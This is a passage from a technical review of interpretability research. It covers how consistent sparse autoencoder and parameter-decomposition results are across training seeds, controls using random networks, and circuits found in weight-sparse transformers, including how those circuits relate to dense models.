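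Another approach is to keep what several runs have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method requires training several SAEs to get one.

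*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each input. Across seeds, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent and codes 35.9% more consistent than the average of six kinds of SAE, on both vision and language models. A better search doesn't always improve consistency, since Nelson and colleagues' stronger encoder reduced it on Pythia-160M.

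*Aligned Training* (2026) argues that the problem arises partly because a latent's reading and writing directions can vary independently. Its training method improved agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Scores are hard to compare across papers, though. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) treats a latent as alive only if the cosine between its reading and writing directions is above 0.1, which filters out latents that collapsed during training.

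### VPD across seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different seeds and, for each part in one run, found the most similar part in another. The table gives the average cosine of these best matches. The last column gives the same average for VPD's random starting values.

| What is compared | Average best match | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions *u* | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, reading directions *v* | 0.52 | 0.13 |
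| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, pieces grouped into components | 0.32 | |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 | |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | |

The figure for whole rank-one pieces looks worse than it is. The cosine between two such pieces is the product of the cosines between their directions,

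$$\cos(u v^{\top},\, u' v'^{\top}) = \cos(u, u')\,\cos(v, v'),$$

so two pieces whose directions each match at 0.7 score only 0.49. Chance agreement is also much lower for whole pieces. Even so, 0.28 is far from 1, and an average can't show how the matches are distributed. If 40% of the writing directions came back exactly and the rest matched no better than at the start, the average would also be 0.48.

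VPD splits its parts the least, but its results are not the most repeatable. Ordinary per-layer transcoders use the whole dictionary, whatever its size, and split latents as it grows, yet at a fixed size two transcoder runs agree much better than two VPD runs. A user who wants to know how many parts a model has would prefer VPD, while one who wants to find the same part again in another run would be better off with a transcoder.

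Much of the difference seems to come from the training signal. When transcoders are trained to match the model's final output, as VPD is, their agreement drops from 0.81 to 0.44, probably because matching only the final output allows more solutions. But this can't fully explain VPD's result, because Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD reproduces the internal activations only slightly worse than when they train it to do so.

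### Whether agreement should be a requirement

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. Networks learn well partly because many different sets of weights solve the same task, and they think there may similarly be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all mechanistically faithful. Other things being equal, they would like decompositions to be consistent, but they consider faithfulness closer to what they want.

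The analogy is not exact. Two networks can differ because many sets of weights solve the same task, but both VPD runs decomposed the same network. One set of weights can also allow many faithful decompositions, as the identity matrix does, but in that case the runs would agree once the interchangeable pieces were grouped. Grouping raised VPD's agreement only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping method was largely untuned, so this is weak evidence against the idea that the runs differ only in how they divide up the same larger parts.

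The different decompositions have also not been shown to be equally faithful. The main VPD decomposition fails badly when a search for harmful removals runs long enough, so two runs may be different approximations, neither very good. If agreement rose as decompositions became more robust, that would suggest a single answer that current training does not find, while continued disagreement among robust decompositions would make the reply of Bushnaq and colleagues much more convincing.

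Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize and routinely measure the consistency of SAEs across runs, so that later work can build on earlier findings. They report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. In a synthetic test, this measure tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true features. On language models, more consistent latents had more similar explanations.

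How consistent the latents need to be depends on the claim. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let people verify that it will never lie. A single SAE can't provide such a list if a third of its latents are missing from eight other runs, since those runs presumably contain latents that it lacks. If someone has found one latent and confirmed by ablation that the model relies on it, it matters much less whether another run would have found the same one.

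### Networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check is to apply a method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the activations, had a language model describe what each latent responds to, and tested whether each description predicted where its latent was active.

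The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. A further control gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. This destroyed the link between words and activations, and the scores fell to near chance.

The latents of the random networks can be meaningful. Particular words are rare in text, and a random network probably passes much of that sparse structure on, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words. These latents describe the input rather than anything the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores miss. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still respond to only one or a few.

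Agreement between seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than explanation scores do, which is probably the best argument for measuring it. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still had high explanation scores.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. In the baseline that came closest to trained SAEs, the writing directions could still turn somewhat, and stricter versions did worse on some tests. With completely fixed writing directions, a JumpReLU SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained one, and a BatchTopK SAE scored about 0.6 on editing facts, compared with 0.73. On classification with a single latent, fixed random directions and trained ones both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. With tens of thousands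 of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

These experiments also suggest why different seeds produce different parts. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the training loss levels off early, while the writing directions are still close to where they started. If an SAE can fit the activations well by adjusting its random initial directions only slightly, each run will keep much of its own initialization.

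Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues' baselines for VPD use its starting values, not a decomposition of an untrained network. Running VPD on random weights would show whether it finds a few thousand interpretable parts there too.

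## Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and parameter decomposition to look for sparse descriptions of networks whose weights are nearly all nonzero. They can instead train a network to have few connections, and then use its neurons and weights as the parts of the explanation.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

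### Holding weights at zero

Training starts with a dense model. After every step, the procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training until it reaches the target. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept.

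Limiting the number of connections favors computations that are spread across fewer neurons. Ten neurons that each carry a tenth of a signal need at least 20 connections, one in and one out per neuron, while a single neuron needs two. Ordinary training does not favor the single neuron, but training with a fixed limit on connections does. Leo Gao's short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes weight sparsity from the sparsity of autoencoders. Weight sparsity limits a neuron's connections, regardless of how often the neuron is active.

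### Circuits with a sixteenth of the edges

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one task, it must decide whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes were much finer than attention heads, and included single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key and value vectors, and single *channels*, which are entries of the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. An edge was a nonzero weight between two nodes.

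Each node had an on/off switch, which gradient descent set by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training text. The target task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

When the sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing only a circuit from the full sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

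Counting edges favours sparse models, though. If 30 nodes feed into 10 others, a dense matrix has 300 edges between them. A matrix with 1% of its entries nonzero would have about three, even if those entries were placed at random. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that edge counts can be misleading. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. The circuits for recognising single classes had about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively, but slightly more nodes.

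The OpenAI result probably isn't only an effect of this kind. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on two-layer models trained on simple stories, counting nodes. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, telling questions from statements, two of the three did, by a smaller margin. Zhang's networks were also less sparse, and had learned their task with dense weights before any were removed.

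### How a sparse model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. Gao and colleagues traced how one sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
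2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type from there to the last position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of the 19 other tokens a score of 0. The mark receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19) ≈ 89% of the attention. If the type is +1 or −1, the head writes about +0.89 or −0.89, provided the type neuron is zero at the other tokens.

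The two neurons, the key and query, and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other behaviour, and only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning across all the training text. So the trace explains how the model closes strings, but not everything these parts do.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This suggests that a long nested list could fool the model. With two open brackets among 20 tokens, it has an average of 0.1, the same as a flat list with one open bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists. It also added an extra closing bracket to flat lists when a comment before the list contained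 unmatched brackets. These successful predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the search for a small circuit didn't optimise for them.

Gao and colleagues chose circuits that seemed simple, and tracing each one took a researcher about a day. They only partly explain how the network does a third task, tracking a variable's type.

### Pruned circuits that the model doesn't use

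Drori also found the circuits in his own sparse models easy to interpret, but several of them misrepresented the model. He zeroed the nodes outside the circuit instead of setting them to their averages, because zeroing usually gave smaller circuits.

One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "when" after "when rita went to the woods" and "is" after the same words with a male name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. In a circuit for the sensible task, a head spread its attention evenly over all the words, whereas in the full model it attended mainly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes responded almost only to names.

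Another task had prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the model should continue with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts that pair a man with a woman. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average, so it can't rely on the second rule. Of 100 searches with different seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found circuits that use the second rule.

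Normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size before each layer, causes part of the problem. With most nodes gone, the rescaling amplifies the rest, so a few nodes can seem to be enough. When Drori fixed the scales at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Their behaviour on same-gender prompts improved in one model but got worse in another.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. In hindsight, he thinks replacing unused nodes with their averages instead of zeros might have given more faithful circuits, though this would require about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues did use averages, but they concede that replacing the unused nodes with values from random text is a much harder test to pass. One of the developers of parameter decomposition suggested using a search to choose which unused nodes to remove,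 as VPD does with its masks.

Sparse weights strictly limit where a neuron gets its input. If it has nine nonzero input weights, no better description of the network will reveal a tenth input. The weights alone don't show which of those inputs matter for a task, and a small circuit shows this only if it predicts what the full model does.

### When a single weight matters

Researchers can also study the connections one at a time because there are so few. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule in code to describe those places.

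To test a rule *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L₀ is the model's normal loss, L₋ the loss without the weight and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where *f* applies, the rule recovers a share

$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_- - L_0}$$

of the weight's effect. A weight passes if its rule recovers at least 75%, if restoring the weight everywhere *else* recovers at most 25%, and if the rule covers no more than half the text. One weight in an OpenAI model passes with the rule that the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring it there recovers all of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers none.

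The study used one of OpenAI's sparse models, one sparse and one dense model from Drori's work, and the dense model Pythia-70M. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight had to pass reliably on average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
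| Drori, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The dense models' scores fall almost to zero under the strictest test. But even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zero weights when they write that most parameters in the sparse models have explanations. They may also undercount the nonzero weights that can be explained, because their rules use only nearby words and can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person".

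A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes, but it can reveal detail that a label for the whole neuron hides. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine inputs distinguish, among other things, one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to dense models, because a mechanism in a dense model may be a rank-one piece spread over thousands of weights, none of which means much by itself.

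### The price, and cheaper kinds of sparsity

Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse if the total number of weights is fixed. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey.

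Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this is due to hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, which can skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

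Making a trained model sparse takes less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) left the weights dense and sparsified the attention links between positions in the text. They added a gate to each link and penalised open gates as long as the loss stayed near its original value. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% of the links remained, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models they studied, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. However, the further training may have changed how the model does its tasks, so the simpler circuits may not describe the original model.

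Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with products of two sparse matrices. After they tuned the nonzero entries, the loss was 3.44. A weight-sparse model with as many nonzero weights, trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text as the tuning used, reached 3.45. The factor of 140 does not count the text used to train GPT-2 itself. The tuning rewarded good predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so this model too may have drifted from the original. Exact factorisations into dense matrices gave circuits with more edges for the same tasks, so the small circuits came from the sparsity and not merely from factorising.

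### From a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model would be more useful if its circuits also explained an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two with *bridges*, small modules that translate activations between the models before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could start in one model, switch to the other partway and still end with the dense model's predictions. A four-layer model has eight such layers, which allow 256 mixtures of the two models, but training covered only those that switch once.

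They tested the link between the two models by editing the sparse model and translating the edit to the dense one. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they set the channel that records the type of quotation mark to its value for a single mark. The translated edit made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

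Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The edits show that the dense model's activations contain a direction for the type of mark and that later layers use it. They don't show that the dense model finds the opening mark with a single head or records its type in a single neuron. Editing along a direction found by a linear probe might have had the same effect, and that wouldn't show that the probe computes the way the model does.

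Two other observations suggest some similarity between sparse and dense models. Dense models of similar ability also make errors on long nested lists, so they may rely on an average too, although other mechanisms could also weaken with length. Sparse and dense models also do poorly on mostly the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different seeds. But this doesn't show that they use the same mechanisms, because different mechanisms can get the same tokens right.

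In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only eight could be active at a time. They then trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of these layers. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the sparse ones, so a dense layer can carry out a sparse computation even when its individual neurons don't reveal it. But this layer learned from a sparse one, and a dense network that learns from text alone may not carry out a sparse computation at all.

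A circuit found in a sparse model is a hypothesis about dense models, because the limit on connections may have ruled out the solution a dense model would learn. Testing the hypothesis requires experiments on the dense model.

### The case for studying sparse models anyway

Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way, but they would like to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3. They think it plausible that the same basic circuits appear in sparse and dense models of all sizes. If so, researchers could use a catalogue of circuits from sparse models to learn what to look for in frontier models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through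 sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the findings don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

Gao considers having to train a new model a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, he argues that when several hypotheses fit the same behaviour, understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. As a small example, the researchers used the bracket circuit to predict which inputs would make the model fail.

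Sparse models can also be used to test other methods, because their parts are visible. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer of their model, giving both the right number of latents and of active latents. The average cosine between a neuron's true writing direction and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Neither method fully recovered the neurons, even though the layer was built to have the sparse structure both methods assume.
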